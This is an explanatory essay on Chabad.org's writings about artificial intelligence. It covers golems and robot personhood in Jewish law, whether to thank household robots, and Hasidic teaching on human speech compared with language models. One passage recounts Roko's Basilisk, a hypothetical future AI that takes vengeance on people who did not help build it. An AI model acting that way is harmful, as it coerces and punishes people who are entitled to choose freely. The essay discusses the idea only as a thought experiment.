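# Chabad.org on Artificial Intelligence and Jewish Teaching

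## The website, its writers on AI, and its readership

Chabad.org is the main website of Chabad-Lubavitch, a Hasidic Jewish movement based in Brooklyn, New York. Since 2016 it has published essays, videos and rabbis' answers to readers about artificial intelligence. Some deal with practical matters, such as whether a Jew may talk to Alexa on the Sabbath. Others discuss whether a robot could ever count as a person, or what people do when they speak that a chatbot does not.

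Hasidism began as a religious revival in eastern Europe in the 18th century. It prized joy and closeness to God in ordinary life, and its followers gathered around spiritual leaders called rebbes. Rabbi Shneur Zalman of Liadi founded the Chabad branch late in that century and made it more intellectual than most. Chabad writers call its seventh leader, Rabbi Menachem Mendel Schneerson (1902–1994), "the Rebbe" and treat his talks as authoritative. Schneerson made outreach to other Jews the movement's main work. Married couples move to a town or university campus, often for life, and run a Jewish centre there. *Should I Say Thank You to My Home Bot?*, one of the AI pieces, says there are more than 6,000 of these emissary couples.

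The site's authors take a certain vocabulary for granted. Torah in the narrow sense means the Five Books of Moses, and in the wide sense the whole of Jewish teaching. The Talmud is the huge record of early rabbis' legal arguments and stories, which took its main form in Babylonia around the sixth century. From these texts rabbis derive halachah, Jewish law, and they go on applying it to cases that nobody in the Talmud imagined. Hasidic teaching is a different sort of literature: talks and treatises in which the rebbes drew on Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, to explain what the soul is and why God made a physical world at all. A halachic ruling binds a Jew's conduct in a way that a Hasidic discourse does not, yet the AI pieces can move between the two within a page. *From Golems to AI*, for instance, starts with a Talmudic story about a man-made man, works through later legal authorities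 and ends with a Hasidic account of speech. (Where the authors write "G‑d", they are following a custom of not spelling the name out.)

### The Rebbe on technology, and how the site began

Many strictly Orthodox communities restrict the internet or try to keep it out of the home, but Chabad adopted it. In *Chabad*, a short essay for the Jewish journal *Sapir*, Mordechai Lightstone (2023) traces the reasons to the Rebbe. According to a midrash, a rabbinic commentary on scripture, God created gold for the Tabernacle and the Temple, though the world did not deserve it. The Rebbe reasoned about technology in the same way. In his view, radio was meant for broadcasting Torah, even though advertisers and armies used it first.

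This claim goes further than permitting the use of new devices. The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology's *A Jewish Theological Perspective on Technology (Orthodox)* also gives technology a place at the root of Jewish theology, starting from the biblical account of creation, and then discusses how halachah regulates it. So the Rebbe was not the only Orthodox thinker to find religious meaning in machines. According to Lightstone, he added that holiness is the reason they exist. *Will AI Replace Us?*, an account of a workshop by the Chabad author Rabbi Simon Jacobson, connects this idea with a line the Rebbe often quoted from Ethics of the Fathers, a collection of rabbinic sayings, that God made everything in the world for His glory.

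His followers acted on it. Lightstone lists radio in the 1950s, telephone relays in the 1970s, satellite broadcasts in 1980 and the early internet by the end of the 1980s. In a Times of Israel blog, Daphne Lazar Price adds fax machines, podcasts and WhatsApp groups to this history, and reports that Chabad institutions now use AI-powered tools to search the Rebbe's teachings.

The website grew out of a request in 1989, when a woman in rural Texas who was allergic to the ink in most books asked Rabbi Yosef Yitzchak Kazen for a prayer book she could use. Kazen typed one out and posted it to FidoNet, a dial-up network of computer bulletin boards. He went on digitising Jewish texts, and in 1993 the project became Chabad.org, which Lightstone says was one of the first 500 sites on the Web.

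Lightstone is not enthusiastic about what the internet has become. He opens by describing social networks whose users grow more isolated and depressed, and he admits the appeal of logging off before rejecting it as untenable. Still, someone who starts from the Rebbe's premise will tend to spend more time asking what AI is for and how to use it well than whether anyone should have built it. The Rebbe died in 1994, long before large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. Chabad writers therefore have to extend his premise, and the conclusions they draw from him about chatbots are their own applications of his teachings about radio, speech, or the soul.

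### What the collection contains

Most of the AI material is organized under one hub page, *Judaism and Artificial Intelligence*. Its introduction summarizes the Rebbe's premise that the Creator planted every technological advance in the world at its beginning, and that since He is also the Author of the Torah, Jews can look there for guidance on each new one. The stated aim is to "harness AI" to make the world kinder, wiser and more harmonious.

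Twelve pieces appear below that under two headings. The eight under "In Thought" include the oldest, which is about Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist abuse within a day of its launch in 2016. Others are about AI-generated pictures, the Tower of Babel, Chanukah, golems (humanlike creatures that a person makes by mystical means) and household robots. The selection is loose enough to include a piece on the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about sacrificing one life to save several, whose summary on the hub does not mention AI. The four pieces under "In Practice" cover the theft of a person's voice, voice assistants on the Sabbath, ethical principles for AI, and whether AI can replace rabbis.

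A separate keyword index, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, adds a piece on how the Torah's laws of damages apply to new technologies, one on what happens when powerful ideas pass from a select few to everybody, and one on human speech. AI is a small part of the site, with a dozen or two items. Neighbouring topics in the same index include medicine, with 135 items, information technology, with 111, and evolution, with 21.

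### Who writes the pieces

The hub lists no authors or dates, but other pages supply several of them. The site's weekly magazine email of 31 October 2024, *Is AI the New Tower of Babel?* (2024), carries Tzvi Freeman's byline, which confirms the author and date of his essay *Is AI the New Tower of Babel* (2024). The date also fits the synagogue calendar, since the portion of Genesis read that week contains the Babel story. The essay warns readers not to use AI tools aimlessly, and the editors used such tools to illustrate it, captioning the pictures "Created using AI".

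Freeman also wrote the site's long essay on language and LLMs, *Human Language Intelligence and Torah*. A list of his work on a local Chabad centre's website, *Tzvi Freeman*, reproduces the essay's opening lines. He describes the ideas as the Rebbe's "from 70 years ago". The talk was given in 1957, so he was rounding, and the essay probably dates from about 2026. Freeman explains that he worked from the talk as his teacher Rabbi Yoel Kahan had delivered it to students, blended in source material, reordered sections and added explanations, so a reader cannot always tell which ideas are the Rebbe's and which are Freeman's. The sources listed at the foot of the essay include a discourse from 1953.

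Freeman has the most unusual background of the group. He grew up in Vancouver, where he became interested early in yoga, Taoism and radical politics. He made his living playing and composing for classical guitar until 1975, then spent nine years studying the Talmud and Jewish mysticism. After that, according to *About The Compiler*, he divided his time between Hasidic storytelling and designing multimedia software. His Chabad.org author page, *Tzvi Freeman*, now lists him as a senior editor who spent five years as *mashpia*, or spiritual mentor, at a rabbinic seminary in Los Angeles. An older biography, *Freeman Tzvi*, describes him as directing the site's "Ask the Rabbi" service and making a series of "Kabbalistic Sci-Fi". He therefore writes about software with experience of building it, though multimedia design is very different from machine learning.

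Eli Rubin, a contributing editor, is a scholar who studied Hasidic literature and Jewish law at the Rabbinical College of America and at yeshivot (Talmudic academies) in three countries, then earned a doctorate in Hebrew and Jewish studies at University College London. His author page, *Eli Rubin*, lists his history of Chabad thought, *Kabbalah and the Rupture of Modernity*, which Stanford University Press published in 2025. His AI essay, "Adam, The Speaking Creature", opens with his being invited at short notice to join a panel on what it means to be human, at a summit on Judaism and AI. The 18Forty podcast episode *Steven Gotlib & Eli Rubin* (28 October 2025) is a recording of him on that panel.

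Rabbi Yehuda Shurpin is a content editor, the rabbi of a Chabad synagogue in St. Louis Park, Minnesota, and the author of a weekly column, "Ask Rabbi Y". His author page, *Yehuda Shurpin*, includes the piece on the laws of damages. *From Golems to AI* also appears to be his, since it follows the format of such a column, with a reader's question and a long reply full of references, but the format doesn't prove who wrote it. The evidence for who wrote the home-robot essay is even weaker. When Anash.org, a news site for Chabad Hasidim, republished it, a reader's comment congratulated "Mordechai" on a nice article, which could refer to Lightstone or to another Mordechai.

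Jonathan Gabay, who wrote *The Fundamental Jewish Principles Guiding the Ethical Use of AI* (24 July 2024), has an unusual background among the hub's writers. The hub credits its contents to "Chabad.org's team of scholars", but Gabay's biography describes a specialist in public relations and branding who has worked on political campaigns and writes about deepfakes and propaganda. It mentions no rabbinic training. The rabbis are a better source for rulings in halachah, but Gabay has professional experience with manipulation by fake media that they may lack.

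| Piece | Author | Date | Form | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Artificial Intelligence, Tay & the Tree" | Unconfirmed | 2016 | Essay | Is this what it would look like if AI took over? |
| *The Fundamental Jewish Principles Guiding the Ethical Use of AI* | Gabay | July 2024 | Essay | Which Jewish principles should govern the use of AI? |
| *Is AI the New Tower of Babel* | Freeman | October 2024 | Essay | Can humanity build with a purpose this time? |
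| *From Golems to AI* | Unconfirmed, perhaps Shurpin | Undated | Q&A | Could a robot be human in Jewish law, or count towards the ten needed for communal prayer? |
| *Should I Say Thank You to My Home Bot?* | Unconfirmed, perhaps Lightstone | Undated | Essay | Do people owe courtesy to machines? |
| "Can AI Replace Rabbis?" | Unconfirmed | Undated | Article | Can software do what a rabbi does? |
| "Adam, The Speaking Creature" | Rubin | Autumn 2025 | Essay | What is a human being, if machines can handle language? |
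| *Human Language Intelligence and Torah* | Freeman | About 2026 | Essay | How does a machine talking differ from a human speaking? |

### How many people read them

In 2023 Lightstone said Chabad.org had nearly 60 million visitors a year across eight languages, and that its "Ask the Rabbi" service answered more than 75,000 people annually. He also said some 215,000 students had taken the site's advanced courses. The "Ask the Rabbi" figure is about 205 people a day, or one for every 800 visitors, which is plausible for a service staffed by a team of rabbis.

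The 60 million is harder to interpret, because the world has only roughly 16 million Jews. Probably a great many of the visitors are not Jewish, and the count also includes the same people several times, as web statistics tend to do when somebody reads on a phone and then on a laptop. *Will AI Replace Us?* gives a lower number, over 50 million users a year, without a source. In the author notes to Shurpin and Posner's *Why Do Jews Toast LeChaim*, Chabad.org describes itself as "the world's largest Jewish informational website". Lightstone writes from inside the movement and does not explain how the visitors were counted, so an outside measurement would be more useful than any of these claims.

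These totals are for the whole site. Someone who comes for a recipe or the time to light Sabbath candles adds to the 60 million and may never see anything about AI. The best sign that one of the pieces went out widely is the October 2024 magazine email. The editors used the Babel essay's title as the subject line, ahead of a quiz on the Jewish new month and an article on what happened to Noah's ark, so every subscriber at least saw the title.

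The visible response outside Chabad.org has been modest. One recipient posted that entire email on a personal blog under the words "Spread some Torah". Anash.org reposted the home-robot essay, but its readers were already mostly Chabad Hasidim. Kip Currier's ethics blog noted Gabay's piece the day after it appeared, reproducing Gabay's biography without discussing his argument.

Rubin's ideas spread the furthest. In September 2025 the podcast 18Forty, hosted by the Orthodox rabbi David Bashevkin, held a small summit on AI and the Jewish community. It was funded by the American Security Foundation, a group with no religious affiliation that works with religious communities on AI. Bashevkin put the attendance at "maybe 50 people, even less". Rubin sat on the opening panel with Rabbi Steven Gotlib of Philadelphia. In the transcript, 18Forty's *What Does It Mean to Be a Human*, Rubin tells the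 audience he is glad that nobody had sent him the questions. He based his answer on the first chapter of Genesis and the Hasidic masters, and then developed it into his essay for Chabad.org. Gotlib started from the same verses but drew different conclusions from them. The podcast released the recording in October to an audience well outside Chabad.

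## Golems, robots and the question of moral status

A reader wrote to Chabad.org after hearing that some robots could now pass the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human being. The reader asked whether Jewish law might someday treat such a robot as human, and whether it could count towards a minyan, the quorum of ten needed for communal prayer. The reply became *From Golems to AI*, which *Judaism and Artificial Intelligence* lists with the subtitle "Can Humanoids Be Jewish?"

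In the early 18th century, a rabbi asked whether a golem could count toward a minyan, which in Orthodox practice requires ten adult Jewish men. Rabbis who write about artificial people have argued over his answer ever since. Counting toward a minyan is an awkward test of humanity, however, because most people don't qualify.

### Rava's man and the missing tenth

The question goes back to a short story in the Talmud, in which Rava, a Babylonian sage, creates a man and sends him to a colleague, Rabbi Zeira. In the translation on Sefaria's *Robot*, a page of sources in an online library of Jewish texts, Rava creates the man "using forces of sanctity". Later commentators explain that he used Sefer Yetzirah, the "Book of Formation", an early mystical text about creating things by combining letters. When Rabbi Zeira speaks to the man and gets no reply, he concludes that a fellow sage made him and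 tells him to return to dust.

Rabbi Tzvi Hirsch Ashkenazi, known as the Chacham Tzvi, had a family interest in whether Rabbi Zeira had killed somebody, because his own ancestor, Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm, had supposedly made a golem too. Jewish Journal's *Of Monsters and Minyans* (2025) dates the Chacham Tzvi's ruling to 1712 and retells the family legend, in which the golem kept growing until Rabbi Eliyahu feared for the universe and pulled the holy name out of its forehead. The golem scarred his face in the struggle.

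In his one-paragraph ruling, *Chakham Tzvi 93*, Ashkenazi first gives a reason to count a golem in a minyan. The Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, and the handiwork of the righteous is their offspring, so a golem made by a righteous Jew might belong to the children of Israel. But he concludes that a golem does not count, because Rabbi Zeira removed one from the world. If it could have served as a tenth man, it would have had a use, and Rabbi Zeira should not have removed it.

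That argument works only if destroying the golem was not murder. To show that it was not, the Chacham Tzvi relied on Genesis 9:6, the verse about shedding human blood. Translators usually render one phrase as "by a human", but the Hebrew can also mean "in a human". He took the verse to cover only a human formed inside another human, as a fetus is in the womb.

Popular accounts tend to combine these arguments. In Jewish Journal's version, the fact that nobody considered Rabbi Zeira a murderer shows that the golem was never fully human. The Chacham Tzvi used the verse to show that killing a golem isn't murder, and relied on the separate argument about waste to show that a golem can't count toward a minyan. Rabbi Tzvi Hirsch Shapiro of Munkacs (1850–1913) reasoned that nobody would need a verse to settle the question of murder if a golem were plainly not human. He inferred that the Chacham Tzvi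 thought it might be partly human, and went on to consider whether a golem could perform kosher slaughter.

The argument from waste is weak. *From Golems to AI* gives a strong version, in which destroying the golem would have been wasteful if it had even a minimal use. But the golem did have a use, since it could walk to Rabbi Zeira's house when Rava sent it. The Chacham Tzvi's son, Rabbi Yaakov Emden, compared it to a dog trained to fetch and carry. Rabbi Zeira destroyed it anyway, so either he did not mind wasting a useful servant or only religious uses mattered to him, and the Chacham Tzvi did not argue for the second possibility. At most, the argument excludes a golem that cannot talk. Rabbi Gil Student, in The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025), calls the reasoning "hardly rigorous" and points out that it rests on legends that nobody has to take literally.

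Emden reached the same conclusion by a simpler argument, and wondered why his father had been in any doubt. He reasoned that a child does not count towards a minyan, even though a child is certainly Jewish and will grow into understanding. A golem has no understanding at all, so of course it does not count either. Rabbi Daniel Nevins reproduces the passage in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a ruling that the Conservative movement's law committee approved by 18 votes to none.

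### Birth, soul, speech and moral choice

The minyan aside, *From Golems to AI* contains several different accounts of what makes someone human, and each has trouble with somebody.

Being born to a human is excellent evidence that someone is human, but it can't be the only way to qualify, because Adam had no mother. *Religion and the Robot*, an essay several decades old that the Orthodox journal *Tradition* put online in 2019, brings him up in asking whether anything without human parents can be human. If the Chacham Tzvi's reading of the verse were a complete definition, killing Adam would not have been murder, and neither would killing a baby that doctors grew entirely in an artificial womb. Mois Navon (2025), in *AI Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, describes the Chacham Tzvi's view as anomalous and cites Rabbi Asher Weiss, a contemporary authority, who found no precedent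 for it. But the Chacham Tzvi was explaining who is liable for murder, and he acknowledged that the verse had other interpretations.

Emden and his brother, Rabbi Avraham Meshulam Zalman, looked to the soul instead. They quoted Kabbalists who taught that only God can draw a human soul down from heaven. A person who uses Sefer Yetzirah can at best animate something on the level of an animal, and Emden called the golem a beast in human form. On this view, Adam counts as human because God breathed a soul into him. But nobody can see a soul. Rabbi Zeira had to speak to the golem to find out what it was, which suggests that in practice people look for signs of a soul.

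Jewish texts traditionally treat speech as the sign of a human being, dividing the world into mineral, plant, animal and *medaber*, "speaker". Many authorities therefore held that a golem cannot join a minyan because it cannot talk. The Chabad.org author notes that, taken literally, this test would exclude people who are unable to speak and admit parrots. It would now also admit any chatbot with a voice. So the usual explanation is that "speaker" means a being with intelligence.

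Some authorities thought that if someone managed to make an intelligent, speaking golem, it could perhaps count toward a prayer quorum, a claim the author calls surprising. In a 1998 article on cloning, quoted in a source sheet on Sefaria, Rabbi J. David Bleich sorted opinions on the golem into four groups. Emden and others rank it with brute animals. Rabbi Zadok ha-Kohen considers it human in every sense. The Maharsha, a major Talmud commentator, and Rabbi Gershon Leiner reserve human status for a golem that can speak. Rabbi Joseph Rosen, in his *Zofnat Pa'aneah*, denies that it is even a living creature. These opinions concern whether a golem is human, not whether it counts for prayer, and a human golem might still not be Jewish. But anyone who sides with the Maharsha and takes "speech" to mean fluent, intelligent conversation will struggle to explain why a modern language model falls short.

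The author avoids the problem by defining intelligence more narrowly, saying that many rabbis use the word to mean moral intelligence or free will, not the ability to store facts and solve problems. A chatbot can discuss right and wrong, but its answers do not show whether it has free will. However, newborn babies and people in comas do not show whether they have it either. Nevins thinks it dangerous to define personhood by any ability, because some people will always lack it. He argues that these people still belong to a class of beings who have the ability, while machines belong to no such class.

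John Loike and Rabbi Moshe Tendler offered a neater solution in 2003. They proposed that a being needs to meet only one of three conditions to count as human: it formed within or was born from a human, it shows moral intelligence, or it can have children with a human. The baby qualifies by birth, and Adam by moral intelligence. This handles the hard cases better than any single test, but it makes machines harder to exclude, because if moral intelligence is enough for Adam, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for a robot that really had it.

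The Chabad.org article doesn't take that step. It ends with a theory from Rabbi Sholom DovBer, Chabad's fifth rebbe, that the power to speak comes from the essence of the soul. On this view, calling humans speakers means that they have unique, God-given souls, which AI cannot replicate. This conclusion is close to that of the Chacham Tzvi's sons.

### Why a robot ranks below a golem

According to *From Golems to AI*, a robot is even less human than a golem. A righteous person brings a golem to life with the secrets of creation, so it has some sort of spiritual spark, while a robot runs on algorithms and has none.

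The ranking could matter in practice, though the author does not go into this. Jewish law allows people to slaughter animals but not to torment them. If a golem is on the level of an animal, its owner might wrong it by treating it cruelly, while a robot without a spark would lack even that protection.

The material cannot explain why clay should receive a spark when silicon does not, since both are lifeless to begin with. The difference has to lie in how the thing was made, but the sources Navon collects create difficulties for the author on this point. Rabbi Shem Tov ibn Shaprut, in 14th-century Spain, regarded Sefer Yetzirah as natural science, which would make a golem-maker a kind of engineer. Weiss, writing about laboratory-grown meat, called a thing's method of creation entirely irrelevant to its status. Someone could reply that holiness makes the difference, because a golem's maker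 has to be righteous and a programmer doesn't. That reply is consistent with the legends but depends on accepting them.

### Could God put a soul in a machine?

The premise that only God gives souls does not rule out a robot with a soul, as the mathematician Alan Turing explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering what he called the theological objection, that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, that God has given souls to men and women but not to animals or machines, and that therefore no machine can think.

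Turing replied that this argument seriously limits God's omnipotence. He thought God could give an elephant a soul if He saw fit, though one might expect Him to do so only alongside a mutation that gave the elephant a better brain, suited to the soul's needs. The same could be true of a machine with the right circuitry. Its builders would not be usurping God's power to create souls, any more than parents do when they have children. In both cases, people would be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

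Emden could accept almost all of this. He denied that a human being can draw down a soul, and Turing never claimed otherwise. Rabbi Meir Abulafia, in medieval Spain, had made a similar suggestion about golems: God would supply the soul if the maker was perfectly righteous. The Chabad.org article's inference from "only God gives souls" to "no robot has one" requires the further premise that God does not give souls to robots. That may well be true, but the golem stories show at most that God declined to give a soul to Rava's golem.

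Turing's reply does not get a robot very far, however. It shows that God could do something, which is no evidence that He has. Turing himself called it "mere speculation" and said that he was not impressed by theological arguments, whatever they supported. His opponent also differed from the Chabad.org author in an important way, because he denied that machines could think. The author is willing to grant a robot analysis and problem-solving, and says only that it lacks a soul. A computer could pass every test Turing had in mind without touching that claim. (The objection still has defenders. Selmer Bringsjord (2010), in *God, souls, and Turing*, argued for it against Turing's "rapid (purported!) refutation".)

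Navon, a philosopher at Bar-Ilan University, is willing to go further than the Chabad.org author and count a conscious machine as a person. He defines a person as a being with a human soul or, in modern philosophical language, human-level consciousness. He bases this on the verse in which God creates humanity in His own image. Commentators have identified that image with reason, free will, creativity, morality and much else, and Navon argues that nearly all of these are capacities of the soul. Being human also requires a human body, he argues, but moral intelligence does not. A conscious machine would therefore be a person of another species. It could not marry a human, but it would have the same moral responsibilities as humans and the same claims on them.

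Navon thinks today's machines have no minds. For future machines, he invokes the rule that when there is doubt about a biblical law, one must be strict. He argues that if people come to have reasonable doubt about whether a machine is conscious, they must treat it as a full person, because otherwise they might be committing murder.

Navon's argument has two problems. It requires the soul and consciousness to be the same thing, yet he concedes in a note that the two can differ, since Jewish law ascribes a soul to someone in an irreversible coma who shows no sign of consciousness. A Kabbalist may well ask why consciousness could not then exist without a human soul. The rule about doubt is also less helpful when a human life is at stake. If a fire threatens a patient and a machine that might be conscious, and a rescuer can save only one, being strict about protecting the machine means being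 lenient about saving the patient. Navon lists sacrificing humans for humanoids among the dangers of granting personhood too freely, but he doesn't explain how much doubt is enough to trigger the rule.

A state could also grant robots legal personhood, whether or not they have souls. Mark Goldfeder, an Orthodox rabbi and legal scholar interviewed in The Times of Israel's *Are you ready for robot prayer quorums?*, wrote that "from the practical legal perspective, robots could and should be people". Legal personhood is a way to assign rights, and granting it would not settle whether switching off a robot is murder under Jewish law.

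### Should anyone thank NEO?

Most people will face the question of a machine's moral status in everyday situations rather than in cases of murder. *Should I Say Thank You to My Home Bot?* asks whether the owner of NEO, a humanoid household robot from the company 1X, should say "please" to it. Chabad.org's hub lists the article with NEO's name in the title. According to Fortune (2026), which gave its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, NEO is five foot six, has a soft body and can unload a dishwasher or water the plants. It also has a built-in language model for answering questions.

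The author says that bots do not feel, love or care about anyone, however convincingly they claim to, and that real gratitude belongs to God and to human beings, who can choose. The prototype in the video needed a remote human operator, who the author says does deserve thanks for folding the socks. The author still recommends being courteous to bots, first citing precedents for respecting objects. When God turned the Nile to blood, Aaron struck the water in place of Moses, because the river had protected Moses as a baby. On the Sabbath, Jews cover the challah, the braided bread, while they bless the wine, so that the bread, which should come first, is not "shamed". Rabbi Isaac Alfasi, an 11th-century authority, is said to have refused to judge a case about a bathhouse because he had once enjoyed bathing there.

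None of these people spoke to the object, so the precedents support restraint more directly than they support saying "thank you". They also seem meant to teach people how to treat each other. The author's footnote on the bathhouse quotes a commentary saying that if one should behave this way towards a thing without feelings, one should certainly do so towards human beings, who have them. Navon finds the same reasoning in a midrash on the ban on steps up to the altar. The ban keeps the priest from exposing himself to the stones, and its purpose is to teach people to respect each other.

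The author mainly argues that someone who barks at a robot for slippers and orange juice may get into the habit of talking to family the same way. The author bases this on the Sefer HaChinuch, an anonymous medieval work, which teaches that the heart follows a person's actions. This is a psychological claim, and the author offers no modern evidence for it. It sounds plausible for small children, but less so for an adult who has sworn at machines for years without treating his family any worse. *Showing Respect when speaking to AI*, an answer on a site about Jewish law, similarly holds that speaking respectfully to an AI has value, even though the prohibition on hurtful speech does not apply because an AI cannot be hurt.

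Rabbi Moss, in Nefesh's *Hey Siri, I'm Sorry!* (2021), also thinks habits matter but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that people thank someone who could have chosen not to help, and Siri has no more choice than an oven. He calls thanking it "the beginning of a very dangerous habit" and compares it to early idolaters thanking the sun for its light. The sun was easier to worship than God because it asked nothing of them. Similarly, someone used to a friendly machine may lose patience with friends who have needs of their own. Moss cites a work by Chabad's third rebbe, so the disagreement is within the same tradition.

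Which of them is right depends on which habit people form, and neither has evidence on that. As a compromise, the home-robot author suggests using different polite words for machines than for people. This would keep the manners and address some of Moss's worry.

Neither author thinks the machine itself has a claim to courtesy. A person who promises to water a neighbour's plants has a duty that concerns the plants, but he owes it to the neighbour. Courtesy to NEO is similar under the argument from habit. If someone could show that being rude to robots didn't affect how he treated people, that argument would give him no reason to be polite to robots. Jewish writers have long disagreed about whether the laws against cruelty to animals exist for the animals' sake or to make people compassionate. Animals can suffer, but for a robot that feels nothing, only the second explanation is available.

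Student worries about what this means for beings that fit no category. A 17th-century rabbi, Yeshayahu Horowitz, defended Joseph's brothers against a charge of sexual misconduct by suggesting that the girls involved were mystical creations. If that reasoning applied generally, Student writes in The Jewish Link, assaulting a lifelike female robot would be perfectly moral. He finds this hard to accept and suggests that people must not harm such beings because society would otherwise become chaotic, a reason that again concerns people rather than the robot.

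One passage in the home-robot article instead imagines machines judging people. The author describes Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI that punishes anyone who could have helped build it but chose not to. In the author's telling, trying to stop the AI dooms people to its wrath, while building it brings its rule closer. The author does not ask why an AI would punish anybody once it existed, and hopes that none of this ever happens. The author is more interested in a cheerful parallel. The prophet Habakkuk speaks of a stone crying out from a wall, and the sixth rebbe, Rabbi Yosef Yitzchak Schneerson, taught that when Moshiach comes the ground will accuse people who walked on it without thinking or speaking words of Torah. The author suggests that phones and household robots may then ask their owners why they never used them to share Torah.

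This comes closer than anything else in the article to a duty owed to the machine, since the machine is the one complaining. It is also hard to reconcile with *From Golems to AI*, which says a robot has no spiritual spark, because here even the pavement has been waiting since the six days of Creation for somebody to discuss Torah on it. But the complaint is about wasted purpose, not manners, so it would not apply to an owner who rudely ordered NEO to read out a page of Talmud every morning.

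## Human speech, machine language and the soul

The golem article ruled out robots using Rabbi Sholom DovBer's idea that speech comes from the essence of the soul. Eli Rubin's "Adam, The Speaking Creature" explains the idea's origin and meaning. Tzvi Freeman discusses similar material in his essay on the Rebbe's 1957 talk. Both men say that AI prompted them to write, but their essays are almost entirely about human beings.

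### From "living creature" to "speaking spirit"

*Part I* of Rubin's three-part essay starts with an oddity in Genesis. God creates light just by saying "let there be light", but after saying "Let us make man", God makes Adam in a separate step.

Genesis uses the same Hebrew phrase, *nefesh chayah*, for animals and for Adam. Onkelos, who translated the Torah into Aramaic around the first century, wrote "living creature" for the animals but "speaking spirit" for Adam. Some later commentators thought God had breathed an intellect into Adam. Nachmanides, a medieval rabbi, took Onkelos to mean that this intellect became a speaking soul once it was inside Adam. Nachmanides also held that the soul was God's own breath, not something made from the elements or derived from the angels, because anyone who breathes into another person's nostrils gives him something of his own soul.

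Rubin concludes that humans stand apart because their soul is divine and speaks once it is in a body, not because of their intelligence, which angels share. God's speech produced the animals, whereas a human being carries the capacity for that speech.

Writers outside Chabad also use Onkelos's reading. In *On God and LLMs*, the computer scientist Cal Newport takes it from Rabbi Shai Held, who understands it to mean that communicating with words is a core part of being human. Chatbots pose a difficulty for this interpretation because they also communicate with words. Rubin avoids the difficulty by turning to Rabbi Shneur Zalman, Chabad's founder, who found two kinds of language in the creation story. The "language of speech" is what God has already said, now fixed as nature. Rubin compares it to memes and lip service, words that anyone can parrot. Adam comes from the "language of thought,"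 the capacity to say something new. Despite its name, this language begins in the inner self but reaches another person.

LLMs learn from words that people have already written, so "language of speech" seems to describe them well, though Rubin doesn't say so outright. Novelty alone would not support the comparison, because LLMs constantly write new sentences and people often rely on stock phrases. For Rubin, the new sentence has to bring out something from within the speaker.

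### Engraved letters, Aristotle and Descartes

The second part of the essay compares this with two philosophical accounts of the soul. For Aristotle, the soul is the form of the body, the principle that organizes its parts into one living thing, so the soul cannot exist without the body. Rubin objects that humans can grasp abstract ideas, which seems to be more than a body's form could do. For Descartes, the soul is a thinking substance and the body a physical one, which leaves him unable to explain how the two affect each other.

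Rubin finds both Aristotle's and Descartes's views in Shneur Zalman's reading of Genesis, though he acknowledges that Shneur Zalman never refers to either philosopher. An animal's body and soul are similar enough to emerge from the earth together, as in Aristotle. Adam's are so different that God has to form the body first and then blow the soul in, which is more like Descartes. Language then connects Adam's body and soul.

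To explain how, Shneur Zalman compared two kinds of letters. Ink letters sit on parchment and are a different substance from it, while letters carved into stone are part of the stone. He taught that the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet are in the soul in this second way, at a level deeper than conscious thought. When a person speaks, the words become more like ink, distinct from the speaker, but they still need a soul to hold them, as ink needs parchment.

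According to Rubin, people can put the same idea in many ways because language begins before any particular wording. The ability to paraphrase is weak evidence for this, because people could paraphrase just as well if they first had thoughts and then found words for them, which is the view he rejects.

Rubin is also unfair to Descartes when he says that language is "missing or marginal" in Descartes's account. In the *Discourse on Method*, in a passage reproduced on the University of Pittsburgh's *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, Descartes gives two ways to tell a humanlike machine from a human, and language is the first. He could imagine a machine that cried out when touched, but not one that would "arrange words so diversely as to respond to the meaning" of anything people said to it, as even the dullest person can. A narrower version of Rubin's claim is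 right, because Descartes treats conversation as a sign that a thinking soul is present, while for Shneur Zalman the soul itself consists of language.

This difference has become important because LLMs now do what Descartes thought no machine could. Unlike people who relied on Descartes's test, Rubin does not have to choose between crediting LLMs with minds and finding another test.

### The talking bird

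At the end of the 19th century, Rabbi Sholom DovBer compared human speech with a parrot's. A parrot can say words because someone has trained it to move its vocal apparatus, so he argued that the apparatus is the source of its words. A human being's words also pass through the throat, but they start in the essence of the soul. That is why people do not call a parrot a *medaber*, a speaker.

Descartes had also discussed magpies and parrots, observing that they pronounce words but can't show that they think what they are saying. A parrot fails his test because it can't hold a conversation. By Sholom DovBer's standard, even a parrot that could converse would fail, and so would an LLM if its words do not start in a soul.

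Rubin adds a story the Rebbe told in 1955. Shneur Zalman caused an uproar on a visit to Shklov, a town whose scholars distrusted Hasidism, by teaching that human souls have integrity but angels are superficial. When the scholars demanded a source, he cited a Talmudic passage about Moses, who went up to heaven and did not eat, and the angels who visited Abraham and only seemed to eat. Moses could have pretended too, but he really went without food.

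Rubin applied the story to AI more directly at the 2025 summit than in the essay, according to the 18Forty transcript. Another participant, Moshe Koppel, had remarked that whenever people say AI can't do something, it does it a few months later. Someone in the audience asked whether any definition of humanity would become outdated in the same way. Rubin replied that he had focused on language precisely because machines are so good at it. He said that a machine can appear to speak, just as an angel can appear to eat, but that speaking with integrity is different.

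This is a good answer to Koppel, because if the difference never lay in ability, no new ability can remove it. But it also means that no conversation could reveal the difference, and the argument gives readers who doubt that people have divine souls no reason to change their minds. The comparison with eating obscures this problem. Abraham could have checked his guests' plates to see whether they had eaten, and pretending to eat doesn't nourish anyone. A chatbot's directions to the station, however, get the traveller there just as well as a human's.

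The comparison is more persuasive for an apology or a message of condolence. If a machine tells a widow that it is sorry for her loss, something seems to be missing. But a reader can explain this as a lack of feeling, since nobody is there to be sorry, without any theory of letters in the soul.

Nobody can see a soul, so people applying Rubin's account would have to check whether the speaker is human, which assumes the connection between humanity and the soul. But the account works better than the legal tests of humanity did for babies and adults who cannot speak, because they would still have the letters engraved in the soul.

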